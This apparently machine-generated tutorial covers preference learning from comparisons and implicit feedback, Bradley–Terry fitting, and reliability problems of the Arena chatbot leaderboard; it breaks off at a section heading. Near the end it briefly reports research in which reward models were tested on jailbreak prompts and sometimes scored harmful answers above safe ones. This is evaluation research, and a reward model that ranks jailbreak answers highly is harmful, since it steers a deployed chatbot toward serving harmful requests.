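# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons and implicit feedback

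## Complete examples and weaker signals of preference

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that predicts what people prefer. Search engines use it to order results, online shops to pick recommendations, and developers of language models to train a model toward the answers people like better. Ordinary supervised learning starts from inputs labeled with the right answer, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in them. Nobody can provide a person's preferences in that form, so companies and researchers usually work from scattered ratings, votes, clicks and purchases.

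Suppose a woman is choosing between four holiday flats, A, B, C and D, and after careful thought would rank them B, A, D, C. Four flats can be ranked in 24 ways, so we can roughly measure how informative each record of her preferences is by counting the rankings it rules out.

If she writes out the full ranking, one of the 24 orders remains. If she only gives B four stars out of five, all 24 remain, because rating one flat doesn't constrain the order until she rates another. If someone asks whether she prefers B or D and she says B, 12 remain. Now suppose the booking site only logs what she does. The first page of results showed A, B and C, and she clicked on B. Reading the click as a preference for B over A and C leaves 8 orders, but that reading is a guess, since she may have clicked by accident. She then books A because B is full that week. Taking the booking to mean that A is her favourite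 leaves 6 of the 24 orders and excludes the true one.

### The definition

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Preference Learning*, describe the field as "inducing predictive preference models from empirical data". A program gets records of some preferences and has to predict others, either for new options or for new people. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier identify two differences from ordinary supervised learning. First, the output is often a whole ranking or a partial order, while supervised learning usually predicts a single value. Second, the training data need not consist of complete examples, which pair an input with its full correct output. For the woman above, a complete example would be a description of her plus the whole order B, A, D, C. The data may instead contain relative preferences or indirect feedback, such as a purchase.

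The wording comes from a technical report by the same pair, *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking* (2003), which also separates preference learning from preference elicitation. Elicitation tries to find out what one individual wants, which depends on asking that person good questions. A preference learner typically has to learn from whatever records exist.

### Scores and preference relations

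There are two ways to represent a person's preferences. One is to give each option x a score u(x), which economists call its utility, so that the person prefers a to b exactly when u(a) > u(b). The other is to record the preference relation itself, which is the set of pairs (a, b) where the person prefers a to b.

Not every preference relation can be represented by scores. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) gives the exact condition for a finite set of options. The relation must be asymmetric, so that a person never prefers both a to b and b to a. It must also be negatively transitive, meaning that if she prefers a to b, then for any third option c she prefers a to c, or c to b, or both. This second requirement can easily fail. For example, a traveller choosing between three identical flats at 100, 110 and 120 euros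 a night may not care about a difference of 10 euros but care about 20. She prefers the 100-euro flat to the 120-euro one and is indifferent within the other two pairs. Indifference means equal scores, so all three flats would need the same score, but the 100-euro flat must also score higher than the 120-euro one.

Even when scores exist, they are not unique. Any increasing transformation of them gives the same order, so 4, 3, 2, 1 represents the woman's ranking as well as 900, 12, 11, 0 does. If we know only the ranking, the size of the gaps between scores has no meaning.

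A program that learns the preference relation directly takes two options and predicts which one the person prefers. It can train on comparisons as they are, and it can represent people whose preferences run in a circle. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, note that researchers commonly observe such circles in humans and animals, so this can be an advantage. It is a problem when the output has to be a ranking. Suppose the program gives a 60% chance that the person prefers A to B, 90% for B over C, and 60% for C over A. No ranking agrees with all three predictions. Finding the ranking that conflicts with the fewest pairs is, in general, computationally very hard (NP-hard), so people often use a simple voting method called the Borda count. It adds up each option's chances against the others, here 1.0 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.7 for C,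 and sorts by the totals. B ranks first, even though the program predicted that the person would more likely prefer A to B.

### Three ranking tasks

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier sort the field's main problems into three tasks, according to what the learner receives and what it must put in order.

| Task | Input for training | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label ranking | Descriptions of people or situations, each with some pairwise preferences among the same fixed options | A ranking of those options for a new person or situation | Ordering four types of holiday flat for a new customer, from age and other personal details |
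| Instance ranking | Items, each with a grade from an ordered scale | A ranking of new items, with higher grades ahead of lower ones | Ordering new conference papers, after training on old ones with grades from "reject" to "accept" |
| Object ranking | Pairwise preferences between items that have descriptions but no grades | A ranking of any new set of items | Ordering the pages that a search engine has found |

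Label ranking and object ranking are easy to confuse because both learn from pairs. Hüllermeier and Słowiński use wine to show the difference. In object ranking, the wines change from one task to the next, and the program represents them by properties such as acidity and density. In label ranking, the program always ranks the same four named wines, but the meal or the time of day changes.

Ordinary classification is a special case of label ranking. If the possible labels are cat, dog, horse and bird, labeling a photograph "cat" gives three preferences: cat over dog, cat over horse and cat over bird. It doesn't rank dog, horse and bird against each other. With k labels, one class label gives k − 1 pairwise preferences, while a full ranking gives k(k − 1)/2.

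How much the missing pairs matter depends on whether one wants to predict the favourite or the whole ranking. In their 2003 report, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier simulated an agent that ranks ten actions by expected utility, and trained one decision tree for each pair of actions. With all 45 preferences per example, the program got the top action wrong in 15.8% of test cases. With only the 9 preferences that a class label contains, this error rose only to 16.7%, but the correlation between predicted and true rankings (1 for identical, about 0 for random guessing) fell from 0.94 to 0.71. With only the 36 pairs that leave out the top action, the correlation stayed at 0.94 but the error on the top action rose to 24.3%. The simulated agent never contradicted itself, so its preferences are easier to learn than a person's.

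### Two axes of feedback

Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2012), in *Preference Learning*, a tutorial, list several ways to sort the signals themselves. Two of them matter most here.

Preference signals can be absolute or relative. A star rating is absolute because it assesses one flat by itself. Pairwise comparisons and full rankings are relative.

The other axis is whether the feedback is explicit or implicit. According to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), people who give explicit feedback know that the system will interpret it as a judgement, whereas implicit feedback comes from people who are doing a task of their own and may not know that their actions will be used this way. Ratings and answers to "B or D?" are explicit, while the click and the booking are implicit. The two axes can combine in any way. A booking is an implicit mark in favour of one flat, and one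 can read a click on one of three visible results as an implicit comparison.

Explicit feedback is easier to interpret than implicit feedback but much scarcer, because most users don't rate things. Implicit feedback accumulates without any extra effort from users. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) gives several reasons to distrust it: a click may be accidental, a purchase may be a gift, or a user may have passed over an item without seeing it.

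### Five differences from supervised learning

A comparison gives the learner a relation but no target value. In supervised learning, a loss function ℓ(y, h(x)) measures how far the program's prediction h(x) is from the right answer y, and training lowers the average loss. "B rather than D" supplies no y. It only implies the constraint u(B) > u(D), where u is the score given to each option, and scores of 2 and 1 satisfy this just as well as 900 and −3. Training usually needs a further rule, such as the Bradley–Terry model, that turns a difference in scores into a probability of choosing B. Hüllermeier and Słowiński add that sometimes there is no right answer. Tomorrow's weather will provide one whatever the forecast, but if the output is a decision, such as which therapy to give, there may be no correct y, only some hint of how well the decision worked out.

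A class label is already the kind of output the program should produce, but a booking isn't, so someone also has to model how the signal relates to the preference. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which is about training agents, uses a general scheme for this. Each piece of feedback is a choice from some set, together with a function that maps the choice to the behaviour it refers to. The preferences inferred from a choice depend on the set. If the woman booked A from the set {A, C, D}, because B was full, the booking correctly implies that she prefers A to C and to D. If B is included in the set, the same booking also falsely implies that she prefers A to B. If she saves two flats, A and B, to a list, the log doesn't show which of two readings described by Benavoli and Azzimonti is right. She may be indifferent between the flats, or she may be unable to compare them,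 perhaps because one is cheaper and the other is nearer the sea.

User behaviour is even weaker evidence of preference with language models. *UPSHIFT* (2026) treats a user's satisfaction with an answer as existing only in the user's judgement, and the user's next message as indirect evidence of it. The user may be trying to get a better answer or just moving the task along, and their goals may have changed in the meantime.

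Standard supervised learning assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed source, but clicks depend on what the site chose to show. The booking site put flat D on the second page. The woman didn't click on it, but that is evidence against D only if she saw it, which is called exposure. The problem can also compound, because if the site ranks D low for lack of clicks, fewer people will see it and even fewer will click.

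Not acting on an option is an ambiguous signal even when the person has certainly seen it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model this for users who copy text from a chatbot's answers. They write the observed signal as a product, Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user likes the answer and T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on that judgement. A copy appears only when both are 1. The other three cases look the same in the log: a user who dislikes the answer but would have copied it if they liked it, a user who likes it but isn't inclined to copy, and a user who dislikes it and isn't inclined to copy.

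Treating every uncopied answer as bad would therefore mislabel many good ones. How often users copy answers they like also depends on the kind of answer. They may copy a good reply to a factual question into their notes, but they rarely copy anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it. If users copy 8% of the answers of some kind, we can't tell from that rate alone whether they like 80% and copy a tenth of those, or like 10% and copy four fifths.

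Finally, people may change their behaviour because a system is learning from it. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which 750 participants used a music player built for the study. The researchers varied whether participants believed that their behaviour would affect later recommendations and what they believed the algorithm learned from. Participants changed their behaviour to suit those beliefs, and nearly half said that they definitely do this on the platforms they use in daily life.

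Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, found the same habit in interviews with 34 users of Chinese social media apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin. Twenty described skipping posts on purpose to steer their feed, and fourteen described clicking on posts for the same reason. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. It is hard to classify as either explicit or implicit, because the action looks like ordinary browsing but the person means it as a message. Most of the participants were between 18 and 25, so the counts are weak evidence about users in general. One woman swiped past posts that didn't interest her but avoided the "Not interested" button, because she believed that if many people pressed it, the post might not reach those who needed it. A program that treated the unpressed button as a sign of mild interest would have been wrong about her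 preferences.

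## Estimating scores from pairwise comparisons

A comparison such as "B rather than D" shows only that B has the higher score. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone found a way to estimate the size of the gap from how consistently people make the same choice when a comparison is repeated. Suppose a taster compares the same two wines blind ten times. She will choose one of them nine or ten times if she likes it much more, but each around five times if she likes them about equally.

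### The random-utility model

In Thurstone's model, each option x has a fixed score u(x). Every time a person judges x, independent random noise ε(x) adds to that score, and the person picks the option with the larger sum. She prefers A to B when u(A) + ε(A) > u(B) + ε(B), which is the same as ε(B) − ε(A) < u(A) − u(B). The probability of this is

P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two noise terms. Thurstone assumed normal noise, which makes F the cumulative normal curve.

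The Bradley–Terry model follows from a different choice, the Gumbel distribution. This is a skewed bell curve whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−x)). Let d = u(A) − u(B). If A's noise happens to be x, then A wins when B's noise is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Averaging over x with the Gumbel density exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), and substituting t = exp(−x), gives

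P(A over B) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t · (1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The chance of preferring A is σ(d), the logistic function of the score gap d. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but Ernst Zermelo had already used it for chess tournaments in the 1920s.

### Fitting the scores

The usual way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the observed results most probable. Let w(a, b) be the number of times a beat b. The log-likelihood is

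ℓ(u) = Σ w(a, b) · ln σ(u(a) − u(b)),

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. Its derivative with respect to one score is

∂ℓ/∂u(a) = Σ_b [w(a, b) − n(a, b) · σ(u(a) − u(b))],

where n(a, b) is the total number of comparisons between a and b. This is the number of times a won minus the number of wins that the current scores predict. Gradient ascent moves every score by a small multiple η of this difference, and repeats.

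A gradient step on a single comparison raises the winner's score by η(1 − p) and lowers the loser's by the same amount, where η is the step size and p is the probability the model gave to this outcome. An expected win with p = 0.9 moves both scores by 0.1η, while an upset with p = 0.1 moves them by 0.9η. Elo ratings in chess use the same update after each game. Because the log-likelihood is concave, this procedure cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

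Now suppose the taster compares three wines. She prefers A to B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B to C in 7 of 10, and never compares A with C. If all scores start at 0, the model predicts 5 wins for A, 10 for B and 5 for C, but the actual numbers are 8, 9 and 3. With η = 0.1, the first step moves the scores to 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2. The steps end when the predictions match the results. For A and B this requires σ(d) = 0.8, so the gap d is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. The gap between B and C is ln(7/3), about 0.85. The gap between A and C is the sum of these, about 2.23, so the model predicts that she would prefer A to C with probability 0.90.

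She then compares A with C ten times and prefers A in only 6. No scores can match all three results, because probabilities of 0.8 for A over B and 0.7 for B over C imply 0.90 for A over C, not 0.6. The new fit is a compromise, with score gaps of 0.71 between A and B and 0.28 between B and C.

| Pair | Observed | Prediction before the A–C comparisons | Prediction after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
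| B over C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Every prediction in the last column is off by 0.13 because, at the maximum, each wine's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, which are 14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C. The model predicts 1.3 too few wins for A against B, so it must predict 1.3 too many for A against C.

Given how often she compared each pair, the fitted scores depend only on these totals. If A had beaten B 7 times and C 7 times, and B had beaten C 6 times, the totals would still be 14, 9 and 7, and the scores would be the same. Those results fit the model almost perfectly, unlike the real ones. We can detect a bad fit, which might come from pooling people with different tastes, only by checking the individual pairs.

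### When the data do not determine the scores

Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so comparisons can determine only those differences. Programs therefore fix one option's score or require the scores to sum to zero.

The comparisons must also connect all the options, directly or through other options. If the taster compares A only with B, and C only with D, we can raise the scores of C and D by the same amount, however large, without changing the predictions for those comparisons, so we can't tell how A compares with C.

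Even connected comparisons may not give a finite estimate. One exists if and only if, however the options are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. L. R. Ford proved this in 1957, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) restates it. An option that never loses violates the condition. If A wins all ten of its comparisons, the model always predicts fewer than ten wins, so each gradient step raises A's score, which grows without limit.

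A common remedy is to subtract a penalty λ · Σ u(x)² from the log-likelihood, which discourages very large scores. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which is about ranking language models, uses λ = 0.01. If there are two options and A wins all ten comparisons, this λ gives a gap of about 5.2 between their scores, or a 99.5% chance that A wins again. With λ = 1, the chance would be 84%. The estimate for an option that never loses therefore depends heavily on the choice of λ.

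### How many comparisons, and of which pairs

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly the error can shrink for a family of models of Thurstone's form, including those with normal and logistic F. With d options and n comparisons, no method can get the worst-case sum of squared errors over all d scores below the order of d²/n. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate if the pairs to compare are well chosen. The average squared error per option is then of order d/n, so ten times as many options need ten times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and halving the typical error takes four times as many.

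Comparing every pair equally often achieves this, as does comparing every option with one central option (a star) or comparing each option with a few others in a pattern without bottlenecks (an expander). A chain, in which each option is compared only with its neighbours, is much worse, with a total error between the orders of d³/n and d⁴/n. The same range holds for a ring, and for two groups in which every pair within each group is compared but only one pair across the groups is.

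The reason is that errors add up along the path between two options. Suppose we have 100 wines and 9,900 comparisons, enough to compare 99 pairs 100 times each. In a star, the gap between any two wines is the sum of at most two estimated gaps. In a chain, the gap between the first and last wines is the sum of 99. If each estimated gap is equally precise, the standard error of the gap between the ends of the chain is about seven times as large as that of the gap between two outer wines of the star.

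For any choice of which pairs to compare, Shah and colleagues use a d × d matrix L, where d is the number of options. Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that involve that option, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the share between that pair. With n comparisons, the total error is at most of order d / (λ₂ · n), where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. This eigenvalue is zero if the options fall into groups with no comparisons between them, and small if only a small share of comparisons link the groups.

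These bounds assume that all scores lie within a known range [−M, M], and they get worse as M grows. If A wins all 100 comparisons with B, we can't tell whether its chance of winning is 99.9% or 99.99%, although these correspond to very different score gaps.

The estimates also depend on the formula that links score gaps to probabilities. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that without such a formula, a connected layout may not be enough to recover the ranking. Suppose we know only that there is a true ranking and that the taster gets every pair right with the same probability, say 70%. In a star, where every wine is compared only with a central one, we could then learn which wines are better than the central one, but never how those wines rank among themselves. Under the Bradley–Terry model we could, because a wine that beats the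 central one 90% of the time must be better than one that beats it 60% of the time.

### Ties and full rankings

The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. The gradient step then pulls the two scores together, unless they are already equal. But ten ties have the same effect as five wins and five losses, and the model can't predict how often ties will occur.

Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model adds a parameter ν for ties. Let π(x) = exp(u(x)). The probabilities of a win for A, a win for B and a tie are in the ratio π(A) : π(B) : ν√(π(A)π(B)). Two equally good options tie with probability ν / (2 + ν), and ties become rarer as the gap between u(A) and u(B) grows. Setting ν = 0 gives the original model. *Before the Action* (2026) uses Davidson's version to rank language models by the hypotheses they propose, with another language model as the judge.

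The standard extension to full rankings is the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. The chance of picking option i from a set is exp(u(i)) divided by the sum of exp(u(j)) over all j in the set. In the first fit of the wine example, the values of exp(u) for A, B and C are in the ratio 28 : 7 : 3. The taster therefore puts A first with probability 28/38, and then B ahead of C with probability 7/10, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.52.

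With two options, Plackett–Luce is the Bradley–Terry model. It also comes from the same noise, since adding independent Gumbel noise to all the scores and sorting the sums gives rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce formula. The odds of choosing A rather than B therefore stay at 4 to 1 whatever else is available. Shah and colleagues also analysed data in which people pick the best of m options, and found that the optimal error is still of order d²/n if m is small and fixed. A larger m changes only the constant.

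### Other kinds of noise

Replacing Gumbel noise with normal noise usually makes little difference, because the normal and logistic curves are nearly identical after rescaling. In the first fit of the wine example, Thurstone's original model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.91 instead of 0.90. The curves differ more for very lopsided pairs, where data are also least informative.

If only a ranking is needed, one can also avoid choosing a distribution for the noise. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) assumes only that the noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never bends upward, and that its variance is at most a known value V. Normal, logistic and Gumbel noise are all log-concave. The goal is a ranking that puts two options in the wrong order only if their true scores differ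 by less than ε.

In this setting, a person ranks the whole set repeatedly. The algorithm records how often each option ranks above each other option, and stops when all these proportions are precise enough. This works because when the noise is independent and drawn from the same distribution, the better option wins more than half the time, whatever the distribution's shape. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of rankings the algorithm needs grows at most as V/ε² when the noise is large compared with ε.

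Estimating scores is harder if the person names only the favourite each time, and the difficulty depends on how rarely the least popular option wins. In a set of ten wines, two bad ones may almost never come first, so it takes a very long time to learn which of them is worse.

### Ranking chatbots from public votes

One large current use of these models is Arena, a website that ranks language models by public votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the site under its original name. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one, a tie, or "both are bad". By May 2025 the site, then called LMArena, had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025).

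*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry fit. Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and each decisive vote as two wins for the same side. It anchors the scale by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. Such leaderboards usually multiply the fitted scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, to match the Elo scale in chess. A lead of 100 points then means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means 51.6%.

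#### Which pairs voters see

The site chooses which models to compare, and because real preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this choice can change the ranking. In the wine example, suppose the true probabilities are the observed 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and we collect unlimited data. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the order is A, B, C. If we almost never compare B with C, the other two pairs determine the fit. B's score is then 1.39 below A's and C's is only 0.41 below, so C ranks above B, even though the taster prefers B to C 70% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that, for chatbots too, the way a site samples pairs can change the ranking even with unlimited votes and constant preferences.

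Arena has sampled models very unequally. Its 2025 policy gave new models a sampling weight of 5 until they had 3,000 votes, the top ten models a weight of 3, and most others a weight of 1. Singh and colleagues found that from January to March 2025, some models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's votes, while the highest rate for the startup Reka was 3.3%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

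The standard correction is to give more weight to votes on pairs that the site rarely showed. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, states that this reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena samples pairs. That is reasonable if the target is the best fit with every pair counting equally, which is also the target in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. But equal weighting is a convention, and when the model doesn't fit the data, a different weighting could produce a different ranking. Reweighting also can't supply votes on pairs the site never showed.

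#### Retired models and changing prompts

Arena never compares the models it has retired with newer ones. Singh and colleagues found that the site had practically stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The mix of prompts also changes over time, so a retired model's score is based on questions that people used to ask. Russian, for example, went from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

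The researchers simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks shifting halfway through. Retiring one model at the halfway point changed the order of the others. Because the researchers chose the simulation's numbers themselves, the result shows that the problem is possible, but not how large it is on the real leaderboard. Arena has since begun publishing a list of retired models.

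#### Private tests

Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and then release one of them. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If a developer publishes the best of several noisy scores, that score will on average be too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlap, but a developer who keeps the higher score still benefits from the noise.

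The size of this inflation in published scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues describe their simulated gain in one place as about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another as about 50 points from 20. Arena objects that the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also says the bias disappears as new votes come in after release, and it now marks scores from private tests as preliminary until there are enough new votes. The new votes should remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. But if the versions differ in quality, a developer that tests many still has an advantage over one that tests a single version, because it learns which one voters like best.

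More appearances also give a developer more prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They also found that a small model's win rate against a Llama model on Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena prompts, was 23.5% when its training mix had no Arena data and 49.9% when the mix was 70% Arena data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena objects that a language model, not people, judges the answers on Arena-Hard. The experiment is still decent evidence that developers can train for the kind of prompt Arena users write.

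#### How stable the rankings are

Huang and colleagues looked for the votes that most influenced the ranking, removed them and refitted the scores. Removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, changed which model ranked first. Random errors would rarely have this effect, because these votes were chosen for their influence. But the top two models were practically tied, so users could learn almost nothing from their order. Rankings from MT-bench, where experts judge answers to carefully written prompts, were more robust.

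Voters may also favour an answer because of its position on the screen. *DSArena* (2026), a leaderboard for AI agents that do data science, adds a position term to the score gap so that the fit can separate this bias from the quality of the answer.

Voters' standards also change over time, but this seems to affect comparisons less than absolute judgements. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The increase also appeared among votes from the same network address, so new users alone can't explain it. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

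## What comparisons leave undetermined

In the Bradley–Terry model, score gaps are estimated from how often people contradict themselves or each other. If the wine taster always chose the wine she liked better, the gaps would not be identifiable, meaning that no number of comparisons would determine them. Even when people contradict themselves, the rate need not measure how strongly they prefer one option to another.

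*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two pairs of chatbot answers. In the first, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives correct medical advice and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Real datasets usually contain even less information, because they have only one comparison per pair of answers.

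A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly, and this matters when training has to trade one improvement against another. Suppose one language model is better at medical questions and another is better at poems. Two developers agree on which answer is better in every case, but one cares more about medicine and the other about poetry. They give identical comparisons but want different models, so any method that uses only the comparisons will choose the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum use this argument to prove that no such method can always find the preferred model. The proof assumes noise-free comparisons. Noisy comparisons could reveal how strong a preference is, but only if people make fewer mistakes when they care more.

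Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected over 25,000 of these judgments. In the most direct test, labelers judged answers to three prompts and then chose between two models that differed only on those prompts. Training on the stated amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for plain comparisons. The amounts are hypothetical, since no money changed hands. Response times, which a later section covers, may also indicate how strong a preference is.

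### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three friends are choosing a wine. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each friend is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match these majorities, because it would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives all three wines the same score, because each wins half of its comparisons. It therefore predicts a 50% split on every pair, when the actual split is 67% to 33%. It would give the same scores if the friends had no preferences at all.

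Language models can also make circular choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare jokes, city populations, isotopes, and people in the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

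The researchers tested strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that choices must satisfy if they come from a single set of scores with Thurstone's kind of noise. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C, whichever happens more often. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the violations were too large to be due to chance. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. Fitting human answers to the Moral Machine also required more than one ranking.

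#### Predicting each pair directly

A program that predicts each pair directly can represent circles, but it needs more computation. Scoring K answers takes K evaluations, but comparing them all takes a number that grows with K². Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by giving each answer a vector v instead of a single number. With two coordinates, the log-odds of preferring answer i to answer j are

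v₁(i) · v₂(j) − v₂(i) · v₁(j).

If we draw the vectors as arrows, i beats j when j lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from i. Three arrows of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, reproduce the friends' 67% for every pair. If v₂ is the same for all answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. On a dataset of circular preferences that Zhang and colleagues built, their model was almost always right, while a Bradley–Terry reward model, which gives each answer a single score, did no better than guessing. This result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how common circular preferences are in ordinary data.

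#### A mixture that no rival beats

Knowing every pairwise probability doesn't settle which option to choose when each one loses to another. One solution is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no rival wins more than half the time on average. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this to language models. They look for the policy π (the rule by which the model chooses its answers) that does best against its strongest opponent:

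π\* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′).

For the three friends, the solution is to pick each wine a third of the time. In the circle from the first section, where A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% and C beats A 60%, the solution is to pick A with probability 2/3, and B and C with probability 1/6 each. Against this mixture, B loses to A by 20 percentage points and beats C by 80, but it meets A four times as often, so the two cancel out. The Borda count put B first because of its large win over C, but that win counts for less here because the mixture picks C only a sixth of the time.

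*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such a mixture exists even when no single option beats all the others. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) find it without a reward model by training a policy against itself.

The mixture also changes smoothly as group sizes change. Munos and colleagues describe three equally large groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. If one group shrinks slightly, a single answer gets the top score, and training on the scores produces a model that always gives that answer, while the mixture still gives each answer about a third of the time.

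In an experiment on summarising text, another language model judged the researchers' best model better than one trained on scores 60% of the time. They warn that this doesn't compare the two methods fairly, because each relied on a different learned model of preferences.

### Pooling people who care by different amounts

Suppose 60% of customers prefer flat A to flat B by 1 unit of utility, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. If everyone picks what they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and its fitted score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. But average utility is higher with B, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units per person. If the majority had the strong preference and the minority the weak one, A would be better by 2.6 units, and the comparisons would be the same.

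Random errors can help here. If these customers choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority picks B more than 99% of the time. B then wins 56% of all comparisons. But if the majority picks A more than about 83% of the time, A again wins most comparisons.

Averaging utility across people makes sense only if one person's unit of utility is equal to another's, and choices alone can't establish that. Someone who rejects such comparisons may accept counting votes instead.

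#### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the model's input, such as who is judging, what day it is, or which instructions the judge received. They prove that if every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others.

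The Borda order matches the order of average utility if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option. Otherwise it may not, even when the majority in every pair prefers the option with the higher average utility. Here is an example with three flats:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
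| Average | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A has by far the highest average, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But everyone prefers B to C, so B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, and the fit ranks B first. If we removed C, A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training on the users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students a lot.

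The researchers measured a similar effect in a dataset from Anthropic, in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 4% of cases, while a model trained on both kinds of judgment did so in 25%.

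Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each answer, and a wide range reveals hidden context. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the figure to 13% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

#### How much average utility is at stake

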